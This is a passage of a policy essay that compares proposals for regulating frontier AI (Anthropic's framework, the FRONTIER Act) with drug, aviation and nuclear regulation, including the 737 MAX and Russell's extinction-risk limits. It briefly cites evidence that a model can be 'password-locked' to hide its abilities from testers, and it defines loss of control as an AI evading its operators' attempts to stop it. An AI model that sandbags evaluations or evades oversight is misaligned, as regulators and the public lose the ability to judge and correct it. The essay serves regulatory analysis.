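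*Certified Safe* proposes that developers test with the scaffolding available at the time, then retest after release with the most advanced techniques. The agency could also add requirements for models with unusual abilities. For example, a model that could find its way around the internet unaided might have to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. The weakness is that somebody can invent new scaffolding the day after approval. When researchers found that models gave better answers if prompted to write out their reasoning step by step, the technique immediately improved every sufficiently capable model, including those already on sale.

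Reviewing applications works better for agents with a narrow job, such as booking hospital appointments, because a reviewer can list what the agent may touch and what happens when it makes a mistake. But many agents do whatever the user types. Like the models inside them, these general-purpose products have no equivalent of the condition a drug is approved to treat. Stein and Dunlop's division of labour is also harder to apply to them, since no single sector's regulator would be responsible. The most natural fix is for the approved setting to specify tools and permissions as well as customers. A developer could then have approval for a model that answers questions, but need further approval before the same model could send emails or spend money.

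### A model that changes every few weeks

*Certified Safe* assumed a new generation of models every one to two years, which was reasonable given the record in 2024. Developers now replace models within months and adjust them in between. For small changes that fix a safety problem, *Certified Safe* would require the developer to notify the agency, and significant cases would then require a sample of tests. The model would stay on sale throughout. Repeating tests may cost little, since much of the expense of an automated test is in building it.

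Another approach is the FDA's pre-specified change control plan, which Hendrix mentions among the programmes that Stein and Dunlop's report draws on. A manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This would suit routine updates to an AI model, provided that the regulator compared each version with the one it originally approved. If it compared each version only with the previous one, many small changes could add up to a very different model.

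Frequent updates also weaken the evidence about safety. Carpenter and Ezell stress that regulators can combine thousands of patients' experiences only because the product and the experience are comparable across patients. Three million test runs without harm put an upper bound on the rate of harm for the version tested. They are weaker evidence about the next version, and nobody has a formula for how much weaker. By the time an incident is reported, the version involved may no longer be in use.

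Approving an application would also require keeping track of the model it runs on. A regulator might approve software that reads X-rays, and the developer of the underlying model might then update it without anyone at the hospital noticing. The approval would have to name a particular version of the model, and the hospital would need a way to tell which version it had. *Certified Safe* discusses identifiers for models, like the ones the FDA requires on medical devices, but suggests they may not work well against a dishonest developer. It also cites evidence that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a weaker one until somebody enters the password. This would be much harder for a regulator to detect than a substituted pill is for a laboratory.

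### A model that never leaves the company

A drug that nobody sells does little harm because it acts only in the body of someone who takes it, and a thief would need a way to manufacture more. A trained model can be stored as a single computer file, and a thief who copied it would have much the same thing as if he had trained it himself, without the cost. The company would still have the original and might not know about the theft. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American research organisation, suggesting that even large investments in security might not stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

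An unreleased model can also act, because testing an agent means letting it do things, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The FDA has power over drug makers because they earn nothing from an unapproved drug. An AI company has a motive to use an unapproved model, because its own engineers can work with it as soon as training ends.

Rules that apply only once a product is sold do not cover any of this. Stein and Dunlop's oversight of the whole life cycle could. Drug law offers a precedent, since a company must make a filing before its first human trial. For AI, the equivalent of that trial might be the first time a developer gives a model to its staff or connects it to outside computers.

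*Certified Safe* covers internal use most fully. The developer would need permission before training, and the data centre's security would have to match the model's value to a thief. Internal use would be a separate setting, perhaps with fewer requirements about bias and more about security. The paper acknowledges that a company could secretly copy the finished model for its engineers, and it lists unapproved deployment among the problems that need significant further work. But it says regulators should be able to detect unapproved training runs fairly easily. That is a reason to attach the rules on internal use to the permission to train, which a developer would find hard to avoid seeking. Detecting a breach of those rules might still depend on employees, as it did at Volkswagen, where an employee who defied supervisors' instructions first explained the emissions cheating to regulators.

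### Training compute as a definition

Any of these schemes needs a rule for deciding which models it covers. Training compute suits a scheme that starts before training, because few other measures could be used that early. A compute threshold also exempts small projects and keeps the regulator's caseload manageable. *Certified Safe* proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, following Biden's executive order. In 2024 no known model had crossed it. Estimates put the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at around 10^25 FLOP, which is now a common legal threshold.

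But the same amount of computation produces more ability each year. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years. Together, these trends divide the cost of a given ability by about four each year (2^1.5 × 2^0.5). An ability that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028. That is close to a projection by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who expected a model with the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model to cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

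If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. If that trend has continued, a developer can now use 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that took 10^25 in the summer of 2024, and a regulator that reviews only models above 10^25 would miss it. These figures are extrapolated from research published by 2024, and the rate may have changed, but at any plausible rate a fixed threshold would eventually miss such models.

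Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem. More companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator's caseload grows to include many models well behind the frontier. *Certified Safe* accepts that the regulator would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload and lower it to catch dangerous models. It suggests several tiers, from a duty to report up to full certification, and would let the regulator change the thresholds as it learned. The regulator could also call in a smaller model with an unusual design. With those additions, compute works reasonably well for deciding which developers must come forward, but it no longer defines a dangerous model on its own.

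Compute thresholds are harder to apply to models that are modified later. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. If the law counts the original developer's compute, the small firm and every other customer who fine-tunes the model will have made a regulated model, even if they did very little work. If the law counts only the compute that the small firm added, almost no fine-tuned copy will reach the threshold, including copies whose makers have removed the safeguards. A firm that adds scaffolding to turn the model into an agent uses no training compute.

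## Certification by authorised examiners: the aviation model

The FAA approves an aircraft's type design, meaning the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define it. A manufacturer that wants to fit new engines or lengthen the fuselage applies to amend the type certificate. FAA engineers review the changes and whatever they affect, while the untouched parts can usually stay under the standards that applied when the agency first approved them. Boeing still builds versions of the 737 under a certificate that dates from 1967. A developer that updates an AI model every few weeks would find this system easier to work under than a rule that treated each altered version as a new drug.

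### From application to fleet

A manufacturer begins by applying for a type certificate and agrees with FAA engineers on which standards the design has to meet. The standards for airliners are public, and many specify a physical test or a number. The structure must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. Everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. If a fan blade snaps off at full power, the engine casing must contain it. Failures that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which the FAA interprets as about one chance in a billion per flight hour. If a design includes a feature the standards do not cover, the agency writes special conditions for it.

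For each requirement, the manufacturer proposes a way to show compliance, such as a calculation, a rig test or a flight test. An examiner checks the result and records a finding that the design complies. A new airliner needs thousands of these findings, and FAA pilots also fly it before the agency issues the type certificate.

An aircraft's type certificate covers only its design. To grant a production certificate, inspectors check that the factory's quality controls will produce aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. An AI developer would have little use for a production certificate, because copying a file introduces no manufacturing faults. The closest AI equivalent of a badly built aircraft is a sound model that is badly set up, with a filter switched off or more permissions than the testers assumed.

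Once an aircraft type is in service, the FAA issues orders to its operators through airworthiness directives. Each directive sets a deadline, and an aircraft that misses it is not allowed to fly. An urgent directive can ground the whole type.

### The manufacturer's own examiners

The FAA has too few engineers to make thousands of findings on every project, so it authorises other people to make most of them. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for the manufacturers, to make findings on its behalf. Under a 2005 rule, it can authorise a whole company instead. The company sets up a unit of its own employees, who check their colleagues' work on behalf of the FAA. The FAA decides which findings to make itself. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff.

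The case for this arrangement is that a manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any official could, and the agency can spend its own time on the riskiest parts. One objection is that the firm under examination pays the examiner's salary. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, which is good evidence for the system as a whole. But the agency approved the 737 MAX during that period, and the plane's two fatal crashes are not in the US record because foreign airlines were flying it.

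### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold. The tester would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators' wishes and evading their attempts to stop it), and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter a release if it judged the risk unacceptable in light of the test. It could use this power only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

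The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an arrangement Amodei calls "regulatory markets". These private testers would be outside bodies, whereas the FAA delegates to Boeing's own staff.

The details are in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test exempts small firms, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants rules its rivals cannot afford. It also means that a small company could train a dangerous model without being covered by the framework. Anthropic accepts that training a dangerous model may come to require less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities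 may make sense later.

A covered company would test its models for the four dangers and publish a summary of the results whenever it released a model that was materially more capable or less protected than its predecessors. At least every six months, it would publish a report on the danger that remains despite its safeguards, including from models it uses only internally. It would report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator.

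The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of the report, stating whether it disagrees with the company about the level of risk. The company could protect trade secrets but could not otherwise control what the evaluator published.

Anthropic expects some companies to go "evaluator shopping", which means hiring whichever evaluator demands the least of them. It proposes that the government rate evaluators on their rigour and, especially when the stakes are high, assign the best ones to developers at random. An industry-wide fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depends on one client. Few such evaluators exist yet, and Anthropic admits that there is no mature evaluation industry. It would like a government agency to be able to do all the evaluations itself eventually.

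The essay and the framework differ on whether a model has to pass anything. Amodei writes that a release should be "blocked or reversed" if a model does not meet high standards of safety, which reads like the FAA's rule that an airliner without a certificate carries no passengers. Under the framework, no model has to pass a test before release. The company tests, publishes and releases, and the outside evaluator's review of the latest risk report may come months afterwards. An agency could then act on any of four grounds:

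- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing further covered models until it corrects the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as a range of options and suggests that legislators might start with the lighter ones.

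So the burden of proof is different from aviation's, and an AI model with inconclusive results would stay on sale. The access rules shift some of the burden back to the developer, since a company that withheld information from its evaluator could lose the right to release its next model.

One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards against overreach would weaken the agency further by forbidding officials to act on their own assessment of the risk and limiting them to the four grounds. An FAA engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can refuse to accept it, but under this safeguard an AI official who thought a qualified and well-briefed evaluator had been too lenient could do nothing. Anthropic reasonably worries that a government might use a power over AI releases to punish companies it dislikes, but the safeguard would make everything depend on the evaluator's judgement.

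### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create evaluators of this kind. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations". Applicants would have to submit their tests and methods and show that they were independent of the AI industry.

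| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Developers that must engage an independent evaluator | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer's, with random assignment suggested for high-stakes cases | The developer's, among licensed organisations |
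| Question for the evaluator | How great is the risk in each of the four areas after safeguards? | Do the safeguards ensure that expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk? |
| Minimum frequency | "Regularly" | Every six months |
| Grounds for restricting a model | Four listed violations | Imminent catastrophic risk |

Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety policies.

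The evaluator's test is close to Hinton's request in November for evidence that a model does more good than harm. But a developer could fail the test and keep its model on sale. The evaluator would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to reply. The evaluator would then give the developer an opinion on the reply, and the developer would pass that opinion to the Commerce Department. To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A first suspension order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence for it at a hearing.

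Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted licensed evaluators for years, praised the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan later moved towards this position, outlining a revision on 19 November that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

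The bill has a good rule for discouraging lenient evaluations. The government must revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A lenient evaluator could therefore lose its whole business. However, the bill also protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits, even after a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary for anyone to take the job, since no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but it leaves the threat of revocation as almost the only incentive for evaluators to be strict.

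Officials may raise its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP but may not lower it, even though the sponsors direct them to account for better algorithms and chips, which are reasons to lower it.

The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that, as of 2 December, states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections, but it is unclear what form their AI policy will take, according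 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026).

Two of the possibilities are stricter than the July text, which would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on AI developers. Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws survive, although Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had not yet released the full text. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed testing high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. This is closer to aviation practice than anything in the bill or in Anthropic's framework.

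### Pass marks without a history of crashes

Many aviation standards exist because an aircraft failed. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked, and British and American regulators then tightened their rules on metal fatigue. Because of accidents like these, examiners have a long list of things to check and numerical standards for many of them.

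AI has almost no such numbers. Anthropic's framework contains no score that a model must reach. Under the FRONTIER Act, each evaluator would propose its own tests, so two licensed evaluators could examine the same model and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, defends this approach by arguing that fixed rules would stay the same while the technology changed.

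Amodei gives some evidence for that view in a footnote to the essay, where he writes that Anthropic, his own company, has repeatedly tried to set itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models. Very often, he thinks, requirements that hardly matter end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A legislature can't rewrite a statute in a week, as a company can with a voluntary policy.

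A wing that can carry a greater load is usually safer, so an examiner only has to set a minimum. An AI model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. Even after more accidents, a pass mark for cybersecurity would therefore have to cover the safeguards and who has access as well as the model's ability. Safeguards and access are harder to measure and easier to change after the test. Automated research is the hardest of the four dangers to set a pass mark for, because a model does no harm by being good at research, and developers are trying hard to make it better.

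Defenders of the aviation model have two replies. The first is that regulators began certifying aircraft before flight was well understood. The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, when engineers knew little about metal fatigue or ice on wings, and the standards grew as they learned. Waiting for that knowledge would have delayed certification by decades.

The second reply is that the FAA already has a tool for novel designs, the special condition. It wrote one in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, a new use of such batteries in airliners. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston, and another overheated on a flight in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 for about three months while Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

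This example shows that a regulator can write a standard for a new technology before there is much experience of it, but that the first attempt may well be wrong. The error was tolerable because nobody died and the FAA and its foreign counterparts had only 50 aircraft to find. A first set of AI pass marks, perhaps beginning with Russell's bans on models that copy themselves or break into other computers, would likewise be tolerable if a mistake did limited damage and the regulator could stop the model afterwards.

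### Delegation and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which tended to lift the nose in steep climbs. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without any action by the pilots. The FAA treated the aircraft as a change to the existing 737. By late 2016 it had delegated about 90% of the project's certification plans to Boeing's unit, and the delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

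Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor and could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but the safety assessment Boeing had given the agency still described the weaker version. The FAA engineers responsible for that assessment and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know how much Boeing had expanded the software. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

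The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Four members of Boeing's authorised unit knew about this, and none told the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the unit's members who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

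In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, including any that can move the controls without the pilot. Before delegating findings about a new safety-critical feature, the FAA must now review the feature and the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react to it. The agency must also approve each member of a company's unit, and a supervisor who pressures them can be fined.

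The AI proposals avoid some of what went wrong. An evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would work for an outside organisation and send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time. An evaluator that found an earlier conclusion no longer held, because the model had changed or shown new abilities, would have seven days to report it. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment to check an evaluator's findings. Anthropic's proposal would also protect employees who report safety concerns to the government, which might have helped at Boeing.

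These rules would have exposed the change to MCAS only if somebody had shown it to the evaluator or the evaluator had known to ask. Boeing knew what it had altered, but an AI developer may not know that a new version of its model has gained a dangerous ability until somebody finds it, and until then even an honest employee has nothing to disclose. An evaluator paid by the developer also has a weaker form of the old conflict of interest, so Anthropic's ideas of assigning evaluators at random and pooling their funding seem better than the bill's reliance on licensing rules alone.

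The lesson that Congress drew in 2020 is also a reason against relying on private evaluators at this stage. If a regulator may not delegate the examination of something new until its own staff understand it, a government would have to do most of the testing of frontier models itself, since most of what matters about them is new. It could hand tests over to private bodies once those tests became routine. Anthropic proposes the opposite order, with private evaluators first and government capacity later. That could start sooner, because an agency would need time to hire people whom AI companies also want. But the FAA could at least judge most of Boeing's findings when it looked at them, whereas a government that relied on private evaluators from the start might never learn to judge theirs.

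### Grounding a model

In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had acted, and kept it out of service for twenty months. The power to ground a fleet does not guarantee that officials will use it in time, but once they did, fewer than 400 aircraft were involved, and airlines knew where each one was.

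Most commercial AI models would be easier to withdraw. Users reach them over the internet and developers run them on computers they control, so a developer can stop serving a model everywhere within hours. The main obstacle is that hospitals or banks may depend on the model and face disruption, as airlines did when they had to cancel flights in 2019. The remedies in Anthropic's framework and the bill could work reasonably well for these models.

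Neither remedy works once a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), because strangers can then run private copies without the developer's knowledge. Obernolte and Trahan's bill partly addresses this by extending emergency orders to fine-tuned versions of the forbidden model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, and who may live in another country.

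It would make sense, then, for the rules to be strictest when a developer publishes a model's weights, but neither proposal does this. The bill counts releasing the weights as a substantial modification of the model, so the developer would have to publish a new report before or at the time of release. The developer would not need anyone's permission. Anthropic would require strong security against theft, noting that a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal it, but its rules for developers include no separate check before they release the weights.

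A regulator could instead require approval only for publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Before publishing them, a developer might offer the model as an online service for some months, during which the regulator could watch for incidents and still have the model switched off. This would burden companies that publish weights because they have no online service to sell, and researchers who rely on open models.

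In the second half of its framework, Anthropic asks governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the dangerous ability came from. Vaccines and repaired software would help against a model that has been stolen or cannot be recalled. Anthropic concedes that such defences take years to build.

Amodei thinks more aggressive measures than those he lists may be needed if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials rather than aircraft, and so threaten humanity as well as public safety. He gives the example of severe biological risk, which he thinks could be much harder to manage than cyber risk because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Aviation regulators can learn from a crash and correct their standards only if people outside the aircraft survive it.

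He would not adopt the stricter rules now because he thinks the danger is not yet definite enough, which is also why he thinks his present proposals would have been hard to target in 2024. This fits poorly with his warning that Congress may take several years to act, and that in those years AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. An aviation-style law passed in 2027 might still be in force when he thought a nuclear-style one was necessary. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by writing the stricter rules in advance and specifying which test results would bring them into effect. Even then, any weights that a company had published under the lighter rules would remain in circulation.

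## Numerical limits on risk: the nuclear model

Aviation regulators have a numerical risk limit, a stated maximum probability of a given harm over a given period or amount of use. Theirs is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework have no such limit. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence" of AI. He has proposed a figure for the worst consequence, human extinction.

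He gave the argument for it in an interview in late 2025, which Whitworth reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Society accepts the risk of a reactor meltdown only below some maximum probability, which Russell puts at 1 in 10 million a year.
2. The worse the harm, the lower the maximum should be.
3. Human extinction is far worse than a meltdown.
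4. Therefore the maximum for extinction by AI should be far lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

Russell compares this maximum with risk estimates from heads of AI companies. Whitworth lists 25% for Dario Amodei, 20% for Elon Musk and 10% for Google's Sundar Pichai. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

He has not always used the same meltdown figure. In a podcast interview that Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) dates to 4 December 2025, he apparently put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million a year, according to Summify's automated summary, *An AI Expert Warning*. His figure for extinction was still 1 in 100 million. If the meltdown figure can change tenfold while the extinction figure stays the same, the nuclear figure is probably an illustration rather than the basis for his limit.

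### What regulators accept for reactors

In 1986 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, adopted safety goals for the risk to people living near a plant, rather than a maximum probability for a meltdown. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At the time, accidents killed about 1 American in 2,000 each year and cancer about 1 in 500, so the goals came to a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

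Checking a plant against these goals requires calculating how radioactivity would spread and who would be downwind, so NRC staff also use two simpler benchmarks. Damage to the reactor core, roughly what the public calls a meltdown, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which a great deal of radioactivity escapes before nearby residents have evacuated, should happen less than once in 100,000. The first benchmark is a thousand times looser than Russell's figure. The NRC can tolerate this because a strong containment building surrounds the reactor, and a core can melt inside it without killing anyone, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

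Some European figures are stricter. Finland's regulator wants new plants to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 100,000 a year and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in 2 million. British regulators aim to keep the risk of an accident that would kill 100 or more people below 1 in 10 million a year at any one site, though they will tolerate up to 1 in 100,000. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell said in February that European plants must keep their failure risk below 1 in 10 million a year. He may have had a rule like this in mind, but the British figure is an objective rather than a requirement, and it applies to accidents that kill many people, not to meltdowns.

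The record is worse than any of these figures. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 7,000 if the three at Fukushima count as one accident because a single tsunami caused them. Counting partial melting at a few small early reactors would make the rate higher. At the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000, we would expect about two meltdowns, which is not far from the record. If the true rate had been 1 in 10 million, the chance of even one would have been about 1 in 500.

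Russell's figure does describe what engineers now claim for new designs. Westinghouse calculated a core damage frequency of about 5 in 10 million a year for its AP1000 reactor. Too few AP1000s will run this century to check that estimate against experience.

### How steeply the limit should fall

Correcting the first premise helps AI developers little, because Russell's second step, from a meltdown to human extinction, lowers the limit only ten to a hundred times. He has put the toll of Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, at about 4,000 lives and a trillion dollars, as Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, two million times as many. If the NRC's looser benchmark for a large early release, 1 in 100,000 a year, is right for an accident like Chernobyl, and the limit should fall in proportion to the deaths, then the limit for extinction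 would be 1 in 200 billion a year, far stricter than Russell's.

Regulators set stricter limits for greater harms. They often plot accidents on an F/N diagram, with deaths on one axis and yearly frequency on the other, and draw a sloping line that accidents must stay under. In the simplest version, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites require it to be a hundred times rarer, on the view that society minds one disaster with a hundred deaths more than a hundred accidents with one death each. Both lines were drawn for industrial accidents. If they were extended to human extinction, the limits would be so low that nobody could tell whether a technology met them.

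Russell has a better argument, which doesn't depend on reactors. In December 2025 he gave evidence before the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk from AI should be comparable to or better than the background risk from asteroids and the like, and that people would accept something close to 1 in 100 million a year. Asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, which matches his figure. In 1986 the NRC also compared a new risk with risks that people already ran, but it was much stricter, setting the limit at 0.1% of the existing risks. The same percentage of the asteroid risk would be 1 in 100 billion a year.

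A limit can also be too strict. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. Nobody can show that a risk is zero, so a regulator who took that literally would have to forbid advanced AI and much biological research. A yearly limit of 1 in 100 million is easier to defend, but it also leaves out benefits. With 8 billion people, that risk amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. If an AI system saved 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, someone who compared only expected lives saved and lost would accept a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 80,000, more than 1,000 times Russell's limit.

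The mathematician Timothy Gowers also counts lives in this way, but to estimate how much good mathematicians could do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but reckons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Justifying a limit as low as Russell's requires either valuing something beyond the people now alive, such as the generations who would never be born, or holding that no company may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Russell holds the second view. In Whitworth's interview, he objects that nobody has given people who want to speed up AI the right to gamble with everyone else's existence.

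Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from the usual formula in risk analysis, R = H × E × V, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value exposed to it and by how vulnerable that value is. If the exposure includes all future generations until the sun burns out, it is so large that almost any hazard becomes intolerable. He also argues that "AI" is not a precise enough name for a hazard to be used in this calculation. This is a fair criticism, and it applies to Russell's figure. A nuclear engineer, by contrast, can say what counts as core damage and which reactor might suffer it.

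### Where one in a billion came from

The limit for aircraft has a clearer origin than Russell's because regulators derived it from an accident rate. They began with the record of airliners already in service, which had about one serious accident in a million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, such as its controls or electrical supply. The regulators decided that a new design should do no worse, which allowed it one accident from system failure in 10 million hours:

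10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

An engineer working on the rudder cannot check a figure for the whole aircraft, so the regulators divided it up. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that could each destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each kind of system failure, not to the whole aircraft, whose total risk from such failures may be a hundred times higher. The official guidance states that the figure of a hundred is arbitrary. The limit also excludes accidents from causes such as pilot error and weather, so it does not measure how safe flying is overall.

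This method cannot produce a limit on extinction risk, because there is no past rate to start from, but it could work for smaller harms. A government could estimate the annual damage from cyberattacks, decide how much of an increase it would tolerate from AI, and divide that increase among the models on sale.

How the limit is divided matters for extinction too. Russell has not said whether 1 in 100 million a year is the limit for one model, one company or the whole industry. If it is for the whole industry, and ten companies each run ten frontier models, then under an equal split each model's limit is 1 in 10 billion a year. If it is for each model, the total permitted risk grows with every release. Aviation regulators can allow the number of accidents to rise with traffic, but humanity can go extinct only once, so a limit on the yearly total makes more sense.

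### Checking the multiplier

Russell claims that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. He gets this figure by dividing an estimated yearly risk by his yearly limit, but most of the estimates he uses are not yearly. The figures that Whitworth quotes for Amodei, Musk and Pichai have no time period, and the answer changes tenfold depending on whether a 10% risk is spread over ten years or a hundred. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI could kill everyone at more than 10% over the next decade, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

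Russell's arithmetic holds for a risk of 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, that risk is about 1% a year, and dividing 0.01 by 1 in 100 million gives 1,000,000, the top of his range. Over thirty years it is about 0.33% a year, which gives 330,000, and over a century it is about 0.1% a year, which gives 100,000, the bottom of his range.

The table below shows the results for other inputs. The 3% and 0.38% are median estimates of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100, from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 3% came from specialists and the 0.38% from superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other questions. The last row is for a sceptic.

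| Risk of extinction | Period | Risk per year | Times over a limit of 1 in 100 million | Times over a limit of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 years | 2.5% | 2,500,000 | 25,000,000 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.33% | 330,000 | 3,300,000 |
| 3% | 78 years | 0.038% | 38,000 | 380,000 |
| 0.38% | 78 years | 0.0049% | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 10 |

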